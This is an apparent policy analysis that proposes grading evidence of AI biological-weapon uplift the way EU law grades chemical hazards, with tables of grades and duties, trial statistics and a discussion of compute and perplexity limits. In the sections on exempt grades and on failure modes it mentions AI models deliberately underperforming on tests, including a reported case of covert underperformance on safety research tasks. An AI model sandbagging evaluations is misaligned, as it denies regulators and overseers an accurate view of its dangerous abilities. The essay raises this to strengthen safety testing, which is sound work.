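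On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

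There is a good reason to count expectations, because progress can be measured only after the research that produced it, and Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. If it waited for proof, the safeguards could come too late. The nearest chemical parallel is classifying an untested substance from a closely related one, though that substance already exists and the expected AI progress has not yet happened.

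Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's evidence in the same way. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not all the reasons for them.

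It is also unclear which duties the finding triggers. Anthropic's plans for logging, security and testing apply once it has met the threshold. But the stricter rule on outside review and the commitments to delay development in some circumstances refer to "highly capable" models, and the filing doesn't name any model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

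*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models in only two situations: if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In any other situation, the company decides whether to pause.

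## How AI duties could be tied to graded evidence

If the law tied duties to graded evidence, AI developers would know in advance what they had to do after each kind of test result, and outsiders could check whether they had done it. No published proposal seems to attach a fixed set of duties to named grades of evidence about AI models, so the scheme below is an illustration. It adapts the CLP criteria to one hazard, material help to novices in making a biological weapon. Its cut-offs and deadlines are examples that lawmakers would have to debate.

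Some published work comes close to tying AI duties to graded evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) covers safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. It recommends showing decision-makers the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case", in which a company gives its evidence for each important claim and a designated assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claim. The assessor would have to justify how much evidence to require, given how severe and reversible an error would be.

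Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts how such thresholds should be designed. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, and that different thresholds should lead to different responses, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or a pause. They were unsure how many tiers there should be.

### Step 1: define the hazard

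The definition has to settle who counts as a novice, how much help is "material" and what exactly evaluators test.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) refers to people with "basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory methods. The scheme combines the two descriptions.

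The grade covers novices only. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can get more from the same help by pooling skills and equipment. A model could therefore have one grade for novices and another for trained biologists, as the nail-gel ingredient TPO has separate grades for harm to fertility and harm to the unborn child.

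Help is material if novices with the model are at least twice as likely to complete a hard stage of the work as novices with only the internet. A stage is hard if fewer than half of novices complete it with the internet alone. (If 55% already succeed, doubling is impossible, because 100 ÷ 55 is only 1.8.)

A hard stage also protects the public only if it can't be bypassed. Suppose a project has two stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each, so the chance of completing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If there are two independent ways to complete the second stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance of completing it rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, and the chance of completing both stages rises to 0.019. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that simple multiplication understates the risk when such alternatives exist. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on stages that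 a novice can't avoid.

Evaluators would test the model with its safeguards off but with the tools that users will have, such as web search. This keeps hazard separate from risk, as in CLP. A filter can limit how many people use a dangerous ability, but the model still has it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists, argues that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. That is the right approach to risk, and under this scheme safeguards affect which duties apply.

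Because the possible harm is catastrophic, some duties can begin at a low probability. Suppose a model with this ability would cause an average loss of €1 billion a year if nobody acted. Filters would avert half of that loss at a cost of €20 million, and withholding the model would avert all of it at a cost of €400 million. Under the decision rule used earlier for chemicals, filters are worth having if the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 20 ÷ 500, or 0.04. Withholding the model is better than using filters only if the probability exceeds (400 − 20) ÷ 500, or 0.76. With these invented figures, a suspicion is enough to justify filters but not to justify withholding the model.

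### Step 2: sort the evidence

| Evidence about a model | Nearest chemical evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials with human participants** | Studies of exposed people | Researchers can assign people at random, but nobody makes a real weapon |
| **Tests of the model alone** | Animal studies | The tests leave people out completely |
| **Inference from a similar model** | Data on a related substance | A newer model is usually more capable than its relative |

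AI trials with human participants have an advantage over most human studies of chemicals because random assignment largely removes confounding, a constant problem in studies of workers exposed to solvents. But the trials have to use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work, so they don't measure the harm directly, as a cancer study does by counting cancers. The closest equivalent for AI would be counting attacks, and a sensible regulator would not wait for attacks to happen.

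People who classify chemicals presume that tumours in rats are relevant to humans. The corresponding presumption for AI, that a model that solves expert problems will also help a novice, seems less secure. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. In this respect, a test of the model alone is more like an experiment on cells in a dish than one on a living animal. Evaluators still need such tests because trials with people are "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" (*BioTIER*, 2026).

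Judging a model by evidence from a similar one works best when the two share most of their weights. If a company gives a model a little extra training, the model probably keeps most of the abilities it already had. Similarly, for the benzidine dyes, the shared breakdown product matters more than the similar structure.

Test scores can also help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating the uplift from a new minor version from its scores on standard tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. With two tests and invented weights, the formula might be:

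extra uplift = (0.3 × gain on test A) + (0.2 × gain on test B)

With weights of 0.3 for test A and 0.2 for test B, a version that scores 10 points higher on A and 20 points higher on B would add 3 + 4, or 7 percentage points of uplift. Researchers need human trials of several older models to estimate the weights, and more trials to learn how far off the predictions tend to be. Large practical trials are still so rare that such a prediction could count only as limited evidence.

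### Step 3: define sufficient and limited evidence

| | Sufficient | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials with human participants** | A randomised trial of practical laboratory work shows material help on a hard stage, and chance and bias are unlikely explanations | A trial suggests material help, but it was small, not randomised or based on written plans |
| **Tests of the model alone** | Two independent teams find that the model matches specialists on long, realistic problems it has not seen before | The model does well on problems that harmless models rarely solve, but the result comes from one team or from short tasks |
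| **Inference from a similar model** | The models share most of their weights, or a successor does at least as well on the same tests | The models resemble each other only in size, training or general test scores |

The requirement for two independent teams follows CLP's rule for animal studies. The problems must be new because, as the UN panel notes, a model may have memorised published answers.

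*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an example of limited evidence. Anthropic's Mythos model outscored at least three-quarters of human experts on one biology test, which the company called an "early indicator, necessary but not sufficient" for the ability to help develop novel weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is at the weak end of the human evidence because this practical study was too small to produce statistically significant results.

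Graders also need to know how evaluators ran each test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, but it doesn't yet cover every relevant detail of trials with people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant to risk but not standardised. A regulator would have to fill these gaps before it could apply the word "sufficient" consistently.

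### Step 4: choose one of five grades

| | Sufficient evidence from the model alone | Limited evidence from the model alone | No positive evidence from the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient human evidence** | Known | Known | Known |
| **Limited human evidence** | Presumed | Suspected, or presumed case by case | Suspected |
| **No positive human evidence** | Presumed | Suspected | Tested without finding, or untested |

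The grid follows CLP except in the last cell, which separates two situations in which CLP gives a chemical no category. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. Graders would therefore judge each kind of evidence separately rather than average the results into one score.

A model with no results of its own takes a related model's grade if there is sufficient evidence that the two are similar. If that evidence is limited, the new model can be graded "suspected" at most. But inference can't clear a model. A successor may have abilities that the older version lacked, so a grade of "tested without finding" for the older version gives little reassurance about the new one.

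To be put in that grade, a model must fail a standard set of tests that any model with the dangerous ability should pass, even when evaluators try hard to bring out its abilities. The UN panel warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, so the grade's name describes the test result and does not call the model safe.

### Step 5: attach the duties

| Grade | Testing and disclosure | Safeguards on use | Security of the weights | Release |
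|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Publish the grade and the reasons; test the safeguards regularly | Filters on every service, with exemptions only for vetted users | Protection against organised criminal groups | Withheld until an independent panel finds that the safeguards prevent material help |
| **Presumed** | Publish the grade and the reasons; complete a practical trial within a year | Same as "known" | Same as "known" | Allowed with safeguards; weights stay private |
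| **Suspected** | Publish the grade and the reasons; start a practical trial within six months | Filters for the most dangerous biology requests | Limits on who can reach or copy the weights | Allowed with safeguards; weights stay private until a trial rules out material help |
| **Tested without finding** | Publish the results; repeat the tests when the grade expires | Training to refuse dangerous requests | Ordinary commercial security | Allowed, including the weights |
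| **Untested** | Run the standard tests of the model alone | Same as "suspected" during testing | Same as "suspected" | Withheld from the public until the tests are complete |

In EU chemical law, the most important step is from "suspected" to "presumed". For AI, it would come one grade lower, at the step into "suspected", because the possible loss is much larger and filters cost far less than a ban. "Known" and "presumed" would also lead to different duties, which they rarely do for chemicals. This is because withholding a useful model is expensive, and a model can be "presumed" dangerous without any evidence that it helps real people cause harm.

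The rule on publishing weights is strict because developers can't reverse the decision. A chemical supplier can relabel or withdraw its drums after a worrying study, but a developer can't retrieve copies of a model's published weights, and the UN panel notes that others can retrain them for malicious purposes. Evidence that arrived after publication would therefore change the grade without protecting anyone.

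### Step 6: set a default, an expiry date and a rule for downgrading

The default for untested models would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. It would also cover modified versions of any model graded "suspected" or higher. Developers that refused to test these models could not sell them to the public, so testing would nearly always make financial sense.

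Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They want the first AI rules to help people identify and study the dangers. The default does this, and the six-month deadline for "suspected" models adds a better kind of study.

Required tests also have costs. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that regulators have little guidance on when demanding an evaluation is proportionate. Under the scheme, every large model gets the cheaper tests, and developers pay for a practical trial only if those tests or other evidence raise concern.

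A chemical keeps the same properties, but what people can do with a model may change as they gain experience and add new tools. The grade "Tested without finding" therefore expires after 12 months, or earlier if the developer connects the model to significant new tools. The three positive grades don't expire, because otherwise a developer could escape its duties by waiting.

The rule for downgrading comes from the EU's criteria for endocrine disruptors, which distinguish serious doubt from conclusive evidence. A trial that raises serious doubt about whether test results apply to novices can move a model from "presumed" to "suspected". Moving it from "suspected" to "tested without finding" requires a practical trial that rules out material help, with the whole 95% range for the effect below a doubling.

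That takes a large trial if few people succeed. Let *s* be the share who succeed without the model and *n* the number of people in each group. If both groups do equally well, the range stays below a doubling when *n* is at least roughly

2 × (1 − s) ÷ s × (1.96 ÷ ln 2)²

Here 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% range, and ln 2 (about 0.69) represents a doubling. If 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the formula gives about 226 people per group, compared with the 76 and 77 in that trial. Researchers would want more than 226, because one group could do a little better by chance and push the top of the range above 2.

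### Step 7: choose who grades

The developer knows its model best and can grade it before release, but it also benefits most from a low grade. The UN panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

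A government can insist on access. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, to allow time to assess its capabilities. But a government may also want its own country's companies to succeed, which gives it a reason to grade them leniently.

An independent panel has less to gain from a particular grade but could easily be too slow. RAC took about 16 months to assess titanium dioxide, and a developer might replace its model several times in that period.

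The scheme therefore has the developer propose a grade before release and apply the duties at once, as chemical suppliers do when they classify their own products. An independent panel with full access to the evidence confirms or changes the grade within 60 days, and the regulator enforces the duties. The panel publishes its reasons and identifies the results the grade depends on, because the EU courts annulled the titanium dioxide classification over one unexplained choice.

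### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

In an Anthropic trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Neither group did laboratory work, so the human evidence is limited.

The model also did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic reported that some outside testers found it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. However, Anthropic ran or arranged these tests itself. Graders would probably call this limited evidence too, because it doesn't include two independent results on long, realistic problems.

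When two sets of evidence are both limited, the grade could be either "suspected" or "presumed". For chemicals, "presumed" makes sense when the human and animal studies have different weaknesses. Here both sets have the same weakness, since neither shows whether a novice could carry out the work by hand, so "suspected" seems the better grade. It also fits what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

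Under the scheme, Anthropic would have needed filters and weight security, both of which it introduced anyway. It would also have had to start a practical trial by November 2025, and an outside panel would have checked the grade. The scheme specifies what evidence would let the company return to lighter safeguards.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, shows why a model's own results should count for more than a related model's. Anthropic found more modest improvements with Sonnet 4, and they did not approach its threshold. Sonnet 4 could have been classed as "tested without finding" if it had also failed the standard tests.

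### Mid-2025 models after the trial of 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the kind of trial that was missing in May. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group with access to the internet only.

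Participants worked on five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instruction or procedures, and stocked some irrelevant materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the safety filters.

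Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their samples did not. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more convenient one after seeing the results.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed all three core tasks** | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| **Grew cells successfully** | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| **Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly all sessions** | 79.7% | 62.5% |

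The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for completing all three tasks or, across all participants, for growing cells. It was significant for growing cells among people who attended nearly all sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

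After seeing that few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

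The results may also understate what a determined person could do. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate, especially for newer models with better tools.

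Under the scheme, these models would stay "suspected". Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on biology tests, but that these tests mostly cover knowledge and short tasks, so that evidence is limited. The trial doesn't establish material help, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes a doubling.

If the scheme had defined material help as a tripling, the whole range would have fallen below the cut-off, and graders could have considered a downgrade. The duties of three companies would therefore depend on a definition that laboratory results cannot settle. That is a good reason to set the definition before anyone runs the trial, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends for evidence standards in general.

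Participants could also switch between models, so the trial gives one result for the models as a group and can't show whether Claude Opus 4 helped more than its competitors. That would be acceptable if developers shared the cost of trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. But a shared trial would be harder to use as evidence against a single model that helped much more than the rest.

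### A new, untested model

Suppose a company gives a "suspected" model extra training and wants to sell the new version next week. The two share most of their weights, so the new version is "suspected" from the start. The company can release it with the existing safeguards while it runs the tests, so customers don't have to wait for a new human trial.

A new company's first model has no close relative, so it is "untested". The company can't release it to the public until it has run the standard tests. If the tests find no dangerous capabilities, the company can sell the model and even publish its weights.

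A model that has passed only an easy quiz, which most harmless models also pass, remains "untested" rather than "suspected" until the company has run harder tests.

### Where the grades change the outcome

A yes-or-no threshold can impose duties only if someone proves that an AI system has a given ability, or it can impose them unless someone rules that ability out.

| Case | Threshold that requires proof | Threshold that requires ruling out | Graded scheme |
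|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4, May 2025** | No duties | All duties | Suspected: release with filters and weight security; start a practical trial |
| **Mid-2025 models after the trial** | No duties | All duties | Suspected: keep the safeguards; run a larger trial before publishing weights |
| **New version of a suspected model** | No duties | All duties | Suspected: release with the same safeguards |
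| **Untested model with no close relative** | No duties | All duties | Untested: no public release before the standard tests |

Either kind of threshold treats all four cases the same, although the evidence differs greatly between them. The graded scheme requires safeguards for three of the models but allows their release, and it delays the fourth for tests that may take only weeks.

The grades still leave out information. The trial of 153 people made a very large effect less likely, but the models stay in the same grade. The panel should publish the estimated effect and its range beside the grade, as RAC could do with potency for chemicals. Another company deciding whether to use the model would learn much more from "suspected, 1.4 times, range 0.7 to 2.6" than from "suspected" alone.

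### Shared grades and national duties

Countries could share the grades and choose their own duties, as they do with the building blocks of the GHS. A country where nobody trains large models has little need for rules on storing weights, but it could require filters on AI services sold there. According to the UN panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A shared grade would give them information they couldn't produce themselves.

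Two international groups already review the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research with guidance from more than 100 experts but makes no specific policy recommendations. Its summary of the companies' precautionary decisions in 2025 shows governments what the companies did, but not how strong the evidence was.

The UN panel has a similar mandate, to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its first report, in July 2026, said the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" on some subjects, including the misuse of biology by non-state groups. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise required for such misuse, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. These findings seem to fit the scheme's "suspected" category for leading models in general, though a regulator could also read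 them as a reason to wait.

The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, rates its confidence in a statement more formally, on five levels from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree (*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, 2025). The AI panel could rate its confidence in a statement such as "leading models give novices material help with biological weapons". It could also express high confidence that they don't, which isn't possible with any of the five hazard grades.

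However, an annual report is too slow for grading individual models. The panel's next report is due for a meeting in May 2027. Even the trial by Hong and colleagues came out almost six months after its last session, and developers had released newer models by then. The international panel could instead maintain the criteria, rate the general evidence, and publish shorter updates in the thematic briefs its mandate already allows. National bodies would then grade individual models.

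One reason to leave the duties to governments is political. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A government that dislikes a national duty can change its own law. If the panel's grade imposed the duty directly, that government would have more reason to pressure the scientists.

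Governments using the same criteria could still grade a model differently, as Britain and the EU did with talc. To get one grade for each model, they would have to accept another country's assessment or appoint a joint panel. The GHS has never required either for chemicals.

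## Where an evidence-graded AI scheme could fail

A scheme borrowed from chemical law could fail for AI in several ways. Test results for an AI model go out of date much faster than those for a chemical. The main study in which rats breathed talc dates from 1993, and regulators could still use it in 2026 because talc has not changed. The company that sells an AI model also usually produces the test results, and the possible harm is far greater than with most chemicals.

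### A grade may apply only to the tested set-up

People can make a model more capable without building a new one by connecting it to tools, having several copies work together, giving it more computing time for each question or training it further. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents achieved a 4.3-fold improvement over single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities.

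Suppose 10% of novices complete a hard stage of weapons work with the internet alone, and 15% complete it with the model as well. That is 1.5 times as many, less than the doubling that the scheme counts as material help. If someone then adds a planning tool and the share rises to 22%, the model passes that threshold even though its weights have not changed.

Further training can make a larger difference. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

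The scheme lets a company sell a new version of a "suspected" model while testing it, because two models that share most of their weights probably have similar abilities. That assumption may be badly wrong after enough reinforcement learning.

Few companies seem to plan for improvements made to a model after pretraining. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Seven scored 10% or less on explaining how these improvements affect their assessments.

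Chemical law has a milder version of this problem. The EU's classification of titanium dioxide covered only powders with enough fine particles, and a model's grade could specify the tools and computing time that evaluators allowed. That would work if the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls what users connect to it, but not if the weights are published, since anyone can then retrain the model. A yes-or-no threshold based on the same tests would have the same weakness, so the solution is better testing rather than fewer grades.

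A model may also perform below its ability in tests. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research tasks.

A regulator could check whether grades still hold by retesting a sample of models every few months with the tools people use. It should worry if scores rise sharply for models that nobody has retrained, or if users keep finding abilities that the tests missed.

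### Results may be out of date before anyone acts on them

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe a sharper change at OpenAI. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Across OpenAI's models, it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Three years of progress at the old rate comes to 0.066. At the new rate, the same progress takes

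0.066 ÷ 0.156 = 0.42 years

or about five months. OpenAI measured this on a small sample of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The exact rate is therefore uncertain.

Under the scheme, the developer of a "suspected" model has six months to start a practical trial. If the trial takes three months and publication another six, roughly as with the trial of 153 novices, the results could arrive 15 months after the grade. The developer may have replaced the model by then, even though 15 months is much shorter than the six to seven years a harmonised chemical classification takes.

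The delay matters less when a trial finds danger, because that result can still raise a successor's grade. A trial that finds no danger can't clear a successor, so the scheme's 12-month limit on "tested without finding" now looks too long. Stelling and colleagues found that Naver, a South Korean company, had specified evaluations every three months, or whenever performance rose sixfold.

Companies can repeat cheap tests of the model alone that often, but not trials with hundreds of people. Few "suspected" models would be on sale long enough to be downgraded, so most leading models might stay in that grade until their developers withdrew them, much as Anthropic's models got stuck in its "zone of ambiguity".

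The panel should record how old the decisive evidence is each time it confirms a grade. If most trials report on models that few people still use, the trials are having little effect on the duties that matter.

### The developer holds the evidence

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score.

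The company policies give this concern some support. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scored above 25% on having outsiders check or contribute to the test protocols. Eight scored 10% or less on setting numerical risk thresholds. Without such thresholds, a company can decide for itself what a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" means.

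Companies can also weaken their commitments. In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped this commitment and said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may do better in practice. Some policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since the assessment. Low scores are understandable in a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared 2025 policies and found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which left nothing to score.

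A developer that chooses its own tests can mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose any one test catches a dangerous model 60% of the time, and the developer runs five independent tests but reports only one. The chance that at least one test misses the danger is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

so the developer can nearly always find a reassuring result to publish.

An independent laboratory can buy a solvent and test it, but outside evaluators usually can't buy the version of a leading model they need, which is the one with its safeguards off.

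The scheme relies on a panel with full access to the evidence. METR has already had some of this access. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can learn from such a disclosure that evidence is missing, but they can't check that evidence. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would leave some grades in dispute.

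Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. That would help, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement, so the panel would need a legal right of access.

A regulator can look for bias by comparing the grades developers propose with the panel's final grades. If the panel raises far more grades than it lowers, developers are probably grading too leniently. If the panel never changes a grade, it may be relying too heavily on the developers' analysis.

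### Waiting for stronger evidence may be too late

If a solvent turns out to be more dangerous than its label indicates, the EU can reclassify it and limit further harm. An attack with an engineered virus might leave no time for such a correction, so critics could argue that the "suspected" category should already carry the heaviest duties.

The decision rule supports them if the possible loss is large enough. In the earlier example, the average loss was €1 billion a year, and withholding the model (for €400 million) was better than using filters (for €20 million) only above a probability of 0.76. If the average loss is €20 billion and filters still avert half of it, the cut-off falls to

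(400 − 20) ÷ 10,000 = 0.038

Many "suspected" models could exceed that. The distinction between "known", "presumed" and "suspected" would then make no difference to the decision on release.

Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty, and want companies to be ready to refuse to release a model that approaches a threshold. Meta's 2025 policy had such a margin. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and would not release one that fell short of that but still gave significant help towards a catastrophe. This margin concerns a model's capability, and acting on "suspected" would add a similar margin for the strength of the evidence.

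The main difficulty is that the cost figure of €400 million assumes customers can switch to other models. If nearly every leading model is "suspected", withholding all of them would cost far more. At €5 billion per model, the cut-off would rise to (5,000 − 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.5, and filters would again be the better choice for many of these models.

Heavy duties would also give developers a strong reason to avoid the "suspected" grade, for example by not following up a worrying result. Graders might demand more evidence before assigning it. The regulator could then act later than if the grade had required only filters.

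For harm on the scale of a pandemic, the critics still seem largely right about release. The grades would be useful for determining what further tests a developer had to run and what evidence would lift its duties, but the scheme gives them a much larger role than that.

Once a year, the regulator could check which models' duties would have changed if it had merged the top three grades. If none would have, separating those grades serves no purpose. Near misses would show that the regulator is acting too late, especially cases in which people with harmful aims got material help from a model graded only "suspected".

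### The case for a simple threshold

A developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it begins, so a regulator can act before a dangerous model exists, without settling a dispute over how to interpret a laboratory trial. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation in which 19 of 45 participants mentioned the advantage of assessing systems before development and deployment. One participant called compute thresholds a "strong, first-line regulatory policy lever". Another noted that they target well-resourced companies and spare smaller ones.

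Five grades also create four boundaries to dispute, instead of the one created by a single threshold. Experts assessing talc largely agreed on the definitions but reached three different results. The titanium dioxide dispute lasted more than nine years. A company would have good reason to contest a valuable model's grade, and might replace the model before the case ended.

Competitors may also find it easier to agree on a number than on a judgement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity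 "a natural metric to track and create limits around", as Don't Worry About the Vase reports.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also favour such a limit, although they prefer other ways to slow development. They argue that a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and that companies could improve an imperfect standard once it existed. This is a serious argument against evidence grades too, because they also depend on experts finding a case convincing.

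However, losses per token can't be compared directly between companies, because models read text in pieces called tokens and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that such a difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard.

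Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might have to read the training algorithms and datasets to find subtler ones, which would require expert judgement after all.

A limit on perplexity also does not cover later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. Lorica describes Anthropic's concerns that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

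Limits on computing power go out of date because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum comment. California's SB 53 covers only models above that figure, so it would miss most of them. (A reply to the comment notes that the largest models may have used more.)

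Another option is to limit what companies use their computing power for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosures and a cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In a supplement, they argue that their basic auditing method would not be robust enough, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

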